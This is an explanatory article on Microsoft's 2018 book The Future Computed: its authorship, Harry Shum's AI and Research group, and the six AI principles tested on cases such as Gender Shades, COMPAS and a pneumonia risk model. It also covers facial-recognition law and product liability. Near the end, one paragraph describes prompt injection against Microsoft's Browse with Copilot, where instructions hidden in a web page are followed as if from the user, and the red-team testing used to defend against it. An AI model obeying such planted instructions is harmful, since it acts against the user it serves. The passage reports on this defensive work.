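# The Future Computed (2018), Harry Shum and Microsoft's Six AI Principles

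## The book, its authors and Harry Shum's AI and Research group

Microsoft's *The Future Computed* is a short book about artificial intelligence (AI) and its role in society. Microsoft released it in digital form on 17 January 2018. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, the head of its AI and Research group, wrote the foreword. The book centres on six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft later based its internal rules for AI on these principles.

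The foreword, three chapters and a brief conclusion fill about 140 pages. The first chapter introduces the technology. Microsoft defines AI as a set of technologies that let computers perceive, learn, reason and help people make decisions, and it credits recent progress to more data, more cloud computing power and better algorithms. Much of the rest of the chapter describes the company's own projects. InnerEye outlines tumours on medical scans so that oncologists can aim radiation. Project Premonition traps mosquitoes and analyses the blood they have drunk for signs of disease. Roxy, a virtual assistant at Australia's Department of Human Services, answered nearly 80 percent of claims officers' questions in early use. The tone is promotional. Microsoft concludes from one test on photographs and one on recorded speech that computers can in most cases see and hear as accurately as people, but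 it concedes on the same page that they may still struggle with noisy rooms and unfamiliar accents.

The second chapter contains the six principles, followed by Microsoft's advice to governments on data, competition and liability. The third covers how earlier technologies changed work, which skills people will need, and how labour law might adapt.

In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, Smith explained why a software company had published a book. He said the technology industry was already discussing these questions and Microsoft wanted to broaden the dialogue beyond it. Shum's message was that AI is there to amplify human ingenuity and that people will have to learn how to live alongside it. There is no reason to doubt that Microsoft wanted a wider debate, but it also had products to sell and laws to worry about, and the book serves those interests too. The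 foreword's first conclusion is that the companies and countries that embrace AI quickly will do best.

### Who wrote it

The book's title page reads "By Microsoft" and names Smith and Shum only for the foreword, though readers often mistakenly credit them with the whole book. In *The Future Computed*, the blog post with which they released the book, Smith and Shum said that they had written the foreword and that their teams had collaborated on the contents. The acknowledgements list 38 contributors, including Eric Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft.

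This matters when quoting the book because the chapters, including the full text of the six principles, are a corporate position that many people drafted. The two men signed only the foreword, which is looser and more personal. It compares an ordinary morning in 1998 with one in 2018 and an imagined one in 2038, when Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana, will wake you at the right point in your sleep and order flowers for your sister's birthday. It also raises the idea of a Hippocratic oath for programmers, and ends by urging engineers to learn more of the liberal arts and liberal arts students to learn more engineering.

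The plea reflects the two men's backgrounds. Smith, who was also chief legal officer, came from the liberal arts, and in 1998 he ran Microsoft's international legal and corporate affairs team from its headquarters near Seattle. Shum is a computer scientist with a doctorate in robotics. According to the University of Hong Kong's profile *Harry Shum*, he joined Microsoft Research in the United States in 1996 and moved to Beijing in 1998 as a founding member of the lab that became Microsoft Research Asia. He rose there from researcher to managing director. He then moved from research to product development and, according to GeekWire, was the vice president responsible for developing Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from 2007 to 2013. In 2013 he became an executive vice president in charge of all of Microsoft Research. Few people at the company had managed both a laboratory and a large consumer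 product, and his next job required experience with both.

### The AI and Research group

Microsoft (2016) announced the new AI and Research group on 29 September 2016. It combined Microsoft Research, then 25 years old, with three product organisations: Information Platform under David Ku, Cortana and Bing under Derrick Connell, and Ambient Computing and Robotics under Vijay Mital. It also included New Experiences and Technologies, a unit for new ventures. GeekWire called the group a fourth engineering division beside Office, Windows, and Cloud and Enterprise. Fortune (2016) reported the change together with the departure of Qi Lu, a senior executive who had once run Bing, so the reorganisation may have been partly a response to his leaving as well as a strategic decision.

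Microsoft Research had long supplied ideas to the product divisions, but its scientists and the engineers who might use their work reported to different executives. Shum said that his task had been to make the labs "even more of a value-creation engine", and that bringing research and engineering closer would get new capabilities to customers sooner. With both under one manager, researchers with a new result in speech recognition, for example, no longer had to persuade a second division to build it into Cortana.

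The group grew quickly. The 2016 announcement put more than 5,000 people under Shum. The book gives about 7,500, in a sentence almost word for word from a post Shum published on Microsoft's blog in July 2017, so the figure was already six months old when the book appeared. GeekWire reported that the group reached 8,000 within its first year. Some of the growth may have come from transfers within Microsoft rather than new hiring. Shum's post lists Azure Machine Learning, a cloud product, among the group's teams, but the 2016 announcement does not.

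The same post introduced Microsoft Research AI, a hub inside the labs for problems that cut across the field. Its aim was to reunite machine learning, perception and language processing, which had become separate specialities. The hub, led by Horvitz, was small compared with the AI and Research group around it. Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* counted 87 people on the hub's staff page.

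### What the reorganisation of March 2018 took away

Ten weeks after the book came out, Shum lost a large part of his product engineering. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, announced on 29 March that Microsoft would have two new engineering teams. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, gave one, for Windows, Office and devices, to Rajesh Jha. The other, Cloud + AI Platform, went to Scott Guthrie, and two new AI teams went with it:

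- AI Perception and Mixed Reality, under Alex Kipman, took the speech and vision teams.
- AI Cognitive Services and Platform, under Eric Boyd, took Azure Machine Learning, the AI development tools and Cognitive Services, the ready-made AI functions that Microsoft sells to other developers.

Shum kept a third engineering team, still called AI + Research. Kipman and Boyd were to "take guidance on all AI-related areas from Harry Shum" and work closely with his group.

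Nadella presented the changes as the opposite of a demotion. He wrote that the group's main goal had been to get research into products faster, and that the changes reflected its strong progress. The analyst Patrick Moorhead took a similar view in SiliconANGLE (2018), where he said that moving AI teams into product groups suggested AI was becoming a real part of products and not just research. On this account, Shum's group had worked as an incubator, and handing its projects to product groups showed that it had succeeded.

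That is a fair account of the company's reasons, but it does not show that Shum kept the same power. He could give advice, but nothing in the email let him veto what Kipman's or Boyd's teams released, and both men now worked in Guthrie's organisation. Outsiders had trouble saying what was left. Fortune (2018) placed all of Microsoft's AI efforts in Guthrie's division, then added in the next paragraph that Shum's team would "live on". The losses continued in October 2018, when the company said that Cortana, the assistant that organised everyone's morning in the book's foreword, would move from Shum's group to Jha's, as reported in Engadget's *Microsoft's Cortana boss is reportedly leaving the company* (2018).

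The timing was awkward for the six principles. The vision, speech and language services that outside customers could build into their own systems were an obvious place to apply them, but Shum, who had put his name to the principles, no longer ran the teams that made those services. He still ran research, and the chief executive still listened to him. He also took part in the Aether Committee, the internal advisory body on AI ethics that he and Smith had set up. These roles may have given him considerable influence, but a product manager with a deadline could disregard advice more easily than an order from the head of the division.

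Shum stopped leading the group on 13 November 2019. DT Next's *Microsoft AI boss Harry Shum to leave firm in 2020* (2019) reports that Microsoft told its staff that day that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, would take over Shum's responsibilities immediately and keep his own. Shum's last day at the company was 1 February 2020, and he was due to continue advising Nadella and the co-founder Bill Gates. In Bloomberg News' *Microsoft’s head of AI and research to leave the company*, neither Shum nor Microsoft gave details of what he would do next.

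He has since founded and chaired a research institute for the digital economy in the region around Hong Kong, according to *SHEN Xiangyang*, a profile by the Chinese university SCUT under the Mandarin form of his name. He has also chaired the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) since March 2023, and HKUST announced his reappointment for three years from 6 March 2026. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Higher Education Forum Highlights Hong Kong’s Strategic Vision as International Talent* (2026) includes a picture of him in that role at a forum in November.

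### The principles before the book

Nadella published a forerunner of the six principles in June 2016, three months before he formed Shum's group. It was an essay in the online magazine Slate called "The Partnership of the Future". ASU News' *In the news* (2016) summarised it as a framework for relations between people and AI. Nadella argued that the useful debate was about the values of the people and institutions who build the technology, and he offered six rules for discussion, each beginning "A.I. must". Coppock reprinted them in full in *Satya Nadella*. Nadella also listed requirements for human beings, including empathy and judgment, which have no counterpart in the 2018 list.

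Shum's post of 12 July 2017 is an intermediate stage. He referred back to Nadella's principles and restated some of them. He wrote that AI tools must assist humanity, that their users should be able to understand how they work and what data they rely on, and that advances in AI should be "as inclusive and unbiased as possible". He did not mention privacy or accountability, so the post is not a complete set of principles. He also acknowledged that Microsoft could not slow the pace of research and did not want to.

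Set against the book, Nadella's list compares as follows.

| Nadella's rule of 2016 | Principle of 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assist humanity and respect human autonomy | None | Dropped from the list; the first chapter keeps the idea as a company aim |
| Be transparent | Transparency | Kept, with "understandable" as the test |
| Maximise efficiency without destroying people's dignity | None | Dropped; its call for diversity passes to fairness and inclusiveness |
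| Protect privacy intelligently | Privacy and security | Kept; security moves into the title |
| Have algorithmic accountability, so that humans can undo unintended harm | Accountability | Reworded as a duty of designers and deployers |
| Guard against bias | Fairness | Reworded as a positive duty to treat everyone fairly |
| None | Reliability and safety | Added |
| None | Inclusiveness | Added |

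Both additions, reliability and inclusiveness, had precedents in Nadella's essay. His rule on accountability included a sentence about designing for "the expected and the unexpected", which is roughly what the book means by reliability. Inclusiveness was not in his list, but in a passage quoted in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*, he wrote that all technology must be inclusive and respectful to everyone. By July 2017 Shum had placed the word "inclusive" next to "unbiased", and six months later *The Future Computed* gave inclusiveness its own heading.

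The book changes the meaning of accountability. Nadella asked for technology whose damage people can reverse, while the book requires the people who design and deploy a system to answer for how it operates. A company can meet the book's requirement without meeting Nadella's by naming a manager responsible for a system whose harm nobody can undo, such as a wrongful arrest or a missed diagnosis. Nadella also states every rule with "must", whereas the book mostly uses "should", except for accountability, where it says people "must be accountable".

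Both dropped rules concern what AI is for and how it affects people's standing in the world. Under the second, Nadella had written that the technology industry "should not dictate the values and virtues of this future". Smith and Shum make a similar point in the foreword, where they admit that those who build AI will not necessarily know best what role it should play in society, but it does not appear in the principles. The six that Microsoft kept or added mostly describe how a system should behave and who is accountable for it. An engineering team can at least begin to check a product against them, which is much harder to do with human dignity. The more technical list of 2018 was therefore the better starting point for company rules, but it gave a team less reason to ask whether a system that passed every check was worth building.

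## What each of the six principles says, tested on hard cases

Microsoft states most of its principles in a single sentence, such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly", then explains each in a page or more. Fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness are values that a system should meet. Microsoft calls the other two, transparency and accountability, "foundational", because the first four cannot work without them. People cannot correct an unfair system if they cannot see that it is unfair, and they may not bother if nobody has to answer for it. This reasoning is mostly right, although the best-known test of a Microsoft product exposed a serious bias without access to the product's inner workings.

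### Fairness

Microsoft defines a fair system as one that makes the same recommendation for everyone with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications. It describes several ways a system can fail to do this. Training data may leave people out, so that a face recognition system trained only on adults fails on children. Complete data may still reflect prejudice in society, so a hiring system trained on employment records in which most software developers are men may go on to favour men. People may also misread a sound result. Microsoft's remedies are diverse design teams, experts in the field concerned, human decision-makers who stay "primarily accountable", and more research into tools that detect bias.

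The Future Computed uses loans to show how people can misread a system's results. Suppose a system gives some applicants a 70 percent risk of default, and 70 percent of people with that score do default. Microsoft warns that lending may be unfair if loan officers take the score to mean "bad credit risk" and refuse everyone who has it, because nearly a third of them would repay.

Of 1,000 applicants with this score, 300 will repay and 700 will not, and the officer cannot tell which are which. Lending to all of them makes money only if the gain on a repaid loan is more than 700/300, or about 2.33, times the loss on a default. Ordinary loans fall far short of that, since the gain is some interest and the loss can be most of the sum lent. An officer who refuses all of these applicants may therefore understand the score perfectly well. Microsoft wants officers to add "sound human judgment", but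 this helps only if they know something about the applicant that the score leaves out.

Microsoft calls such a system "highly accurate", but the system it describes is only calibrated, which is a weaker property. A system that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the bank choose between them.

Calibration also doesn't stop a score from burdening one group more than another. For example, a bank might use a score that is calibrated in each of two groups of 100 applicants, and refuse everyone scored at 70 percent.

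| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 70% risk | 50, of whom 15 would repay | 20, of whom 6 would repay |
| Applicants at 20% risk | 50, of whom 40 would repay | 80, of whom 64 would repay |
| Repayers whom the bank refuses | 15 of 55 (27%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Defaulters to whom the bank lends | 10 of 45 (22%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

Among people who would have repaid, the bank refuses those in group A three times as often as those in group B. It still follows Microsoft's definition exactly, because it treats everyone with the same score alike. It could equalize the refusal rates by lending to some of the high scorers in group A, but then it would be treating people with the same score differently because of their group.

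A cleverer score would not get the bank out of this, and researchers had proved as much before Microsoft published its book. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the different kinds of error. In terms of loans, it reads:

share of repayers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of defaulters refused

Here p is the share of the group who default, and v is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. In the example, v is 0.7 for both groups, but p is 0.45 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Because p differs, the bank cannot make the two groups match on both of the other quantities while v stays equal.

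Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They wanted a score to be calibrated in each group, to have the same average in both groups among people who default, and to have the same average in both among people who repay. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups default equally often. Even approximate fairness requires data close to one of those two cases. The proof also covers scores that people assign, so a loan officer would face the same limits.

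The dispute behind this work was about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants in the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed. Microsoft cites ProPublica's article in an endnote to its hiring example but does not discuss the dispute. Its principle promises not to affect "similarly situated groups" differently. Microsoft did not need to include formulas, but it should have acknowledged that a company has to choose in which sense it will treat groups alike.

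### The test of Microsoft's face classifier

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) came out in February 2018, a month after the book. It tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Because existing test sets contained mostly light-skinned faces, the two researchers collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of their skin types.

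Microsoft's classifier had the lowest overall error rate of the three, 6.3 percent, but that average hid large differences:

- 0.0 percent for lighter-skinned men
- 1.7 percent for lighter-skinned women
- 6.0 percent for darker-skinned men
- 20.8 percent for darker-skinned women

The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's errors on these portraits were all on darker-skinned women, so poor photographs do not explain the gap.

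The researchers had sent their paper to the companies on 19 December 2017, with company names removed. Microsoft replied in a statement, quoted by Quartz, that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. In June 2018 it announced that it had cut errors by a factor of up to 20 for darker-skinned people and by a factor of nine for all women. It had expanded its training and test data, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The announcement gave no error rates, but when researchers repeated the test that August, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, which confirmed the improvement, at least on those portraits. Microsoft made the repair within months, which suggests that the problem had been due more to neglect than to difficulty.

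Other biases are harder to repair. The same announcement discusses an image search for "CEO", which returned mostly pictures of men. Fewer than 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were women at the time, so the result was roughly accurate, and more representative data would not change it. Bing's engineers were still looking for a solution.

Microsoft has since defined fairness more specifically. *What is responsible AI?* lists quality of service, availability of resources and stereotyping as separate concerns. The face classifier, the loan and the image search fit these three categories. A team using this list knows which kinds of unfairness to look for, but still has to decide whose errors count.

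### Reliability and safety

Microsoft wants AI systems to work safely in normal use, in unexpected conditions and under attack. It asks developers to test them rigorously, check the quality of the training data, keep records that others can audit, involve experts in the field, and give users a way to report faults. It also asks developers to plan when a system should seek human input and how it should hand over control.

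The hard case is a research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

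Microsoft concludes that people with expert knowledge must oversee AI systems. That is true, but the experts also need systems they can understand. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the error was found because one system expressed what it had learned as rules, and anyone with medical knowledge could read the rule about asthma and see that it was dangerous. The project's neural networks were more accurate. On one set of patients, they had an 86 percent chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, against 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The networks had almost certainly learned the same thing about asthma, and the team knew how to correct that. But nobody could find out what else the networks had learned, so the team rejected them and used models that people could read.

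Testing would probably have missed the error. If the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, asthmatics survive in both sets, and the dangerous rule makes the system look better. Keeping asthmatics out of hospital would have followed the data, although Microsoft writes that it would have "run counter to what the data revealed". The data did not show what would happen to asthmatics without intensive care, and only someone who knew how hospitals treat them could notice the gap.

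### Privacy and security

Under the privacy and security principle, AI systems must obey privacy law, give people control over how others use their data, and protect that data from theft. Companies should record when they collected data and on what terms, and audit who uses it. Microsoft defends the principle on practical grounds, arguing that AI needs data and that people will not share theirs unless they trust those who hold it.

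That argument already contains a conflict between protecting privacy and supplying AI with data. Later in the chapter Microsoft writes that better AI services often need "as much relevant data as possible", and it urges governments to open public datasets and avoid rigid privacy rules. It hopes technology will ease the conflict. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Companies can also remove names and other identifying details.

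These methods are useful, but the face classifier shows their limits. Microsoft made it fairer by gathering more faces and paying attention to skin tone, gender and age. Removing the identity from a photograph of a face leaves no face to train on. IBM built a new dataset for the same purpose from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to that use. Noise can also hurt fairness, because the same amount distorts the figures for a group of 50 people far more than for a group of 50,000. A company that wants to know whether its product fails a minority needs good data about that minority, but its members may have sound reasons not to provide it.

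### Inclusiveness

AI systems "should empower everyone and engage people", and developers should look for barriers that might exclude someone. This passage is strongest on the one billion people in the world with disabilities. AI can provide real-time captions for people who cannot hear and visual recognition for people who cannot see. The first chapter describes Seeing AI, a phone app that reads out signs and menus, counts money, and can tell a blind user in a meeting that a man and a woman across the table are smiling.

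That last function is the hard case. It gives a blind person information that everyone else in the room already has, but it also infers the man's and the woman's sex and mood without their consent. The same technique would be much harder to defend in a job interview. When Microsoft withdrew such inferences from its general face service in 2022, it kept them in Seeing AI, as Fortune (2022) reported. This seems a sensible compromise, but the company reached it by asking who would use the technique and for what, and the 2018 principle gives little help with either question.

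The passage then turns to assistants with "emotional intelligence". Microsoft believes that AI does most good when it combines this with cognitive intelligence, and it describes assistants that check what a user meant and adjust to the people and places that matter to that user. The link to inclusion is hard to see. Microsoft does not name anyone whom an assistant with less emotional intelligence would exclude, and the benefit it mentions at the end is that people will use and trust AI systems more. In the first chapter, Microsoft concedes that AI had only "the most rudimentary ability" to understand human emotion. An assistant that had this ability would need to observe its user closely, which raises the privacy problem again.

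### Transparency

Transparency means that AI systems "should be understandable", especially when they help make decisions that affect people's lives. Microsoft rightly argues that publishing an algorithm will rarely achieve this. A neural network's algorithm is mostly a general procedure for adjusting numbers until they fit the examples. The network's decisions depend on those numbers, of which there may be millions, so reading the code would not show why a bank refused a particular applicant. Microsoft therefore asks designers to describe the main elements of a system clearly and to consider whether a simpler model would do the job.

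That helps people understand the system, but not a particular decision. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know what counted against her and what she could change, which a description of the training data does not tell her.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a simpler model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, and from a few pairs of facts. Doctors can see each contribution on a graph. Being under 50, for example, lowers the risk score by about 0.25, and being 85 or older raises it by about 0.35. On data from 14,199 patients, this model slightly outperformed random forests, a standard method that is much harder to read, so transparency here did not reduce accuracy. The model also revealed other suspicious patterns, which supported the earlier team's worry about what else its networks had learned. Chronic lung disease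 and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

The method suits problems like this one, with 46 named facts about each patient, but not photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Outsiders found the face classifier's flaw by giving it faces and counting its mistakes. When nobody can interpret how a system works, that kind of test may be more useful than an explanation, provided that someone thinks to break down the results by group.

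### Accountability

The last principle, accountability, is that the people who design and deploy AI systems are responsible for them. Microsoft suggests borrowing methods from healthcare and privacy, checking regularly that those methods work, and setting up internal review boards like its own Aether Committee.

The rule is clear when one company both designs and deploys a system, but Microsoft sells AI as a component. Suppose Microsoft trains the face classifier, a software firm builds it into an entry system for a women's changing room, and a gym attendant relies on it to turn away a dark-skinned woman. The phrase "design and deploy" covers at least Microsoft and the software firm, without indicating how they should divide the blame. The passage on fairness points to the attendant, because it makes people "primarily accountable" for important decisions about others.

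Yet the attendant knew the least. When Buolamwini and Gebru ran their test, Microsoft's service returned only a label, male or female, with no measure of confidence, and its documentation did not mention the training data. Microsoft set the cut-off between the two labels, and customers could not adjust it. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed, which here puts much of the responsibility on Microsoft. The book partly addresses this by asking developers to give customers the information they need to monitor a system. Whether the woman could claim compensation is a question of liability law, which Microsoft treats separately.

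Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability more strictly for systems that analyse faces, as reporting how well a system performs on each group of people and working to close the gaps. An outsider can check whether a company has done this more easily than whether it has kept a promise to be accountable.

### What the list leaves open

Microsoft does not rank its principles, although they conflict in several of these cases. Making a face classifier fairer required more personal data. The pneumonia team gave up some accuracy to get a model it could understand, and Seeing AI helps blind users by making judgments about the people around them. A fixed ranking would probably have been a mistake, since privacy should only sometimes give way to fairness. But without one, the outcome depends on who decides and what they must consider, and the book offers only the Aether Committee and a general call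 for discussion.

The other gap is that no principle addresses how people can avoid losing control of machines "as they become increasingly intelligent and powerful". This is one of the four questions that open Chapter 2, and the other three, on fairness, safety and privacy, each have a matching principle. The closest Microsoft comes to an answer is in the pages on reliability, where it recommends testing systems, having people judge when to use them and whether to keep using them, and handing over to a person in critical situations. This is reasonable for a program that scores loans or patients, but it depends on designers knowing what the system is for and a person having time to step in.

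Neither assumption is safe for the general-purpose models that Microsoft sells in 2026, or for agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* keeps the six headings but changes their content. In 2018, developers were to show that a system worked within "a clear set of parameters", but reliability now extends to uses for which it "wasn't originally intended". Under accountability, Microsoft now asks how people can be "accountable and in control", so the list now includes the fourth question.

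Much of the book's advice still applies. One of Microsoft's case studies for 2026 is Browse with Copilot, a feature that performs tasks on the web. A main risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Before launch, Microsoft had testers try realistic attacks, added several layers of protection, and released the feature as a preview with controls for users. The book recommended similar measures against manipulation. Another case study covers memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which keeps information about users from one conversation to the next. As in 2018, usefulness conflicts with privacy, because an assistant that remembers more is more useful but also holds more information that could leak.

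Human judgment and handover carry over less well to web agents. A doctor can check a prediction against the patient before acting on it. An agent may take dozens of steps in a few minutes, and some, such as sending a message, can't be undone. A user who has to approve every step might as well do the task alone, but without any approvals, the user finds out about a mistake only afterwards. Designers have to decide which steps need approval, and the 2018 principles contain no guidance on how to do so.

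## The book's argument about law, liability and jobs

Microsoft did not think principles alone would be enough. In the foreword, Smith and Shum call the opposite view "unrealistic and even misguided", because some people will use AI to do harm, just as criminals used the post for mail fraud and the telegraph for wire fraud. In a lecture about the book at Princeton University, Smith asked whether we want only ethical people to behave ethically, or everyone, and said that getting everyone to do so is the job of law, according to the notes in Princeton CITP's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*.

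The harder question is when governments should legislate. The foreword's answer has four steps:

1. AI technology develops until it is mature enough for rules.
2. Society reaches a consensus on the principles that should govern it.
3. Developers and users work out best practices for living up to those principles.
4. Governments, now better informed, write rules for everyone.

Smith and Shum expected this to take more than a couple of years but "almost certainly less than two decades", and they warned against doing nothing in the meantime. Microsoft adds that existing laws on privacy, credit, employment and car safety already apply to AI.

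The first step is the weakest because The Future Computed doesn't explain how to tell when AI is mature. AI has changed so much since 2018 that a government following this advice literally would still be waiting. The second chapter repeats the argument without this step and argues only for "sufficient time" to settle principles and practices. That version is easier to defend, since lawmakers need to know what they want a law to achieve.

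### The privacy analogy

Microsoft supports this order with the history of privacy law. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published a report on the growing stores of personal data in government computers. It proposed the Fair Information Practices, a short set of general principles, one of which was that no database of personal records should be secret. Over the following decades these principles shaped American laws on education, health and financial records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built on them in its Privacy Guidelines. The European directive of 1995 then built on the guidelines, as did its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect four months after the book came out.

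This history is good evidence for agreeing on principles. The 1973 committee was thinking of mainframe computers, yet its ideas still shape the rules for smartphones. But computing was far from mature in 1973, so the example does not support the first step. Laws did not always come after principles, either. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, three years before the American report, and Congress passed a Privacy Act for federal agencies in 1974, a year after it.

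The analogy also shows that a country can have principles for decades without passing a national law to enforce them. Microsoft called for a national privacy law in the United States in 2005. When Smith recalled this in July 2018, 45 years after the Fair Information Practices, Congress had still not passed one.

Such a wait leaves some people unprotected. Old laws cover some harms from AI, such as racial discrimination in lending, but in 2018 they gave little protection to people the police might track through a city with face recognition. Companies, meanwhile, gain from the delay because they can sell their products without the cost of compliance, acquire customers who will later oppose strict rules, and help write the best practices that lawmakers may copy. This doesn't prove that Microsoft recommended patience for selfish reasons, but governments should know that the advice came from an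 interested party.

The best argument against legislating early is that the law may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots with many uses then became popular, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act. A law written in 2018 would probably have had the same fault. But lawmakers did fix the draft, and governments can also amend laws after passing them, so this is a better argument for laws that can be revised than for having no laws.

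### Smith's campaign for a facial recognition law

Smith himself stopped waiting within six months. In June 2018 critics discovered an old Microsoft marketing post about a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was then separating migrant children from their parents. The post said the agency might use facial recognition. Microsoft found that the contract covered only email, calendars and similar office work, but by then people inside and outside the industry were demanding that technology companies restrict how governments used their products.

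Smith replied on 13 July with Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), which called for regulation and for an expert commission to advise Congress on it. He argued that it made more sense to ask elected governments to regulate companies than to ask unelected companies to regulate governments. He added that restraint by one company would achieve little if its competitors kept selling the technology. He compared the technology to cars, whose makers had resisted regulation for decades before seat belts and air bags became standard.

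In July, Smith also reversed the book's first premise, published in January, that a technology's immaturity was a reason to hold off. After mentioning the biases that researchers had found in facial recognition, he wrote that the technology's "relative immaturity" made the public questions more pressing.

By 6 December Smith no longer wanted to wait for a commission. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he asked governments to start passing laws in 2019, admitted that "we don't even know all the questions", and warned that the problems would be much harder to contain in five years. Without a legal minimum, he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between responsibility and sales. He wanted laws that would:

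- make companies document the limits of their systems and let outsiders test them
- require human review before decisions with serious consequences
- require businesses to tell people when they use facial recognition
- limit continuous police surveillance of a named person to cases with a court order or an emergency.

On consent, he asked for little. Anyone who walked into a shop past a clear notice would count as having agreed.

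In the same post that called for a law, Microsoft adopted six principles of its own for facial recognition: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. No one had yet established best practices.

In early 2019 Washington State considered a bill, drafted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to ban government use of facial recognition until the state's attorney general could report that it was equally accurate across skin colours, genders and ages. Microsoft, however, lobbied against the bill and supported a less restrictive data protection bill, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*.

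The law that Washington passed in March 2020 was much closer to Smith's proposals. Smith acknowledged in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* (2020) that its sponsor in the state senate, Joe Nguyen, also worked for the company. The law, set out in Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, took effect in July 2021. An agency must publish a report on the system it wants to use and hold at least three public meetings. It may use the system for ongoing surveillance only with a warrant, in an emergency, or under a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one. Police may not suspect someone of a crime on the basis of a match alone. Suppliers must let outsiders test their systems through an "application programming interface or other technical capability", a phrase that also appears in Smith's post of December 2018. If the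 tests find materially unfair differences between groups, the supplier has 90 days to produce a plan to reduce them and start carrying it out.

These are real protections, and the testing rule would have helped the *Gender Shades* study. But the law covers only state and local agencies, so shops and employers do not have to post the notice Smith wanted. It also gives individuals no right to sue, as Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law* reported. The governor vetoed a task force to study the technology's abuses and accuracy because the budget had no money for it.

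The ACLU's state branch objected that the law let agencies keep using a biased technology before the affected communities had decided whether they wanted it. The law's rule on human review requires only a trained person with authority to change the decision, which the branch criticised because people tend to defer to computers. In Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*, Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University argued that pre-empting calls for bans let technology companies "steer the conversation". By then, lawmakers in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota had taken up bills with nearly identical language on human review.

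A company can therefore gain from early law as well as from delay. Smith's proposals would have restrained Microsoft's less careful competitors while keeping the market open, whereas the bill Microsoft opposed would have closed part of that market. Smith's argument that one company's restraint achieves little is still sound, and it applies to most uses of AI. It is unclear why the book had not made this argument.

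### Negligence and strict liability

The Future Computed argues that existing negligence law is the right way to handle compensation for injuries caused by AI. Under negligence, the maker of an AI system pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The book's reasons are that AI can bring large benefits, that society is used to automated systems, and that researchers are working to reduce the risks. These are reasons for optimism about AI, but they do not explain why an injured person should bear the cost of an accident when the maker was careful.

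The alternative is strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In the pneumonia case, suppose a hospital had relied on the system that rated asthmatics as low-risk, and had sent home a patient who then died. Under negligence, the family would have to show that the developer had been careless. The developer could truthfully answer that it had tested the system on thousands of patients by the usual methods and that the system had done well. Under strict liability, that diligence would be no defence, but the family would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the death.

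The European Union has chosen strict liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Software developers and AI system providers can now face the same kind of liability as manufacturers of physical goods (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which helps claimants who cannot see how a system works.

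The directive differs less from negligence than it first appears. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges will have to decide what that means for a system known to make some mistakes. A maker can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither the woman turned away from the changing room nor the refused loan applicant could use it.

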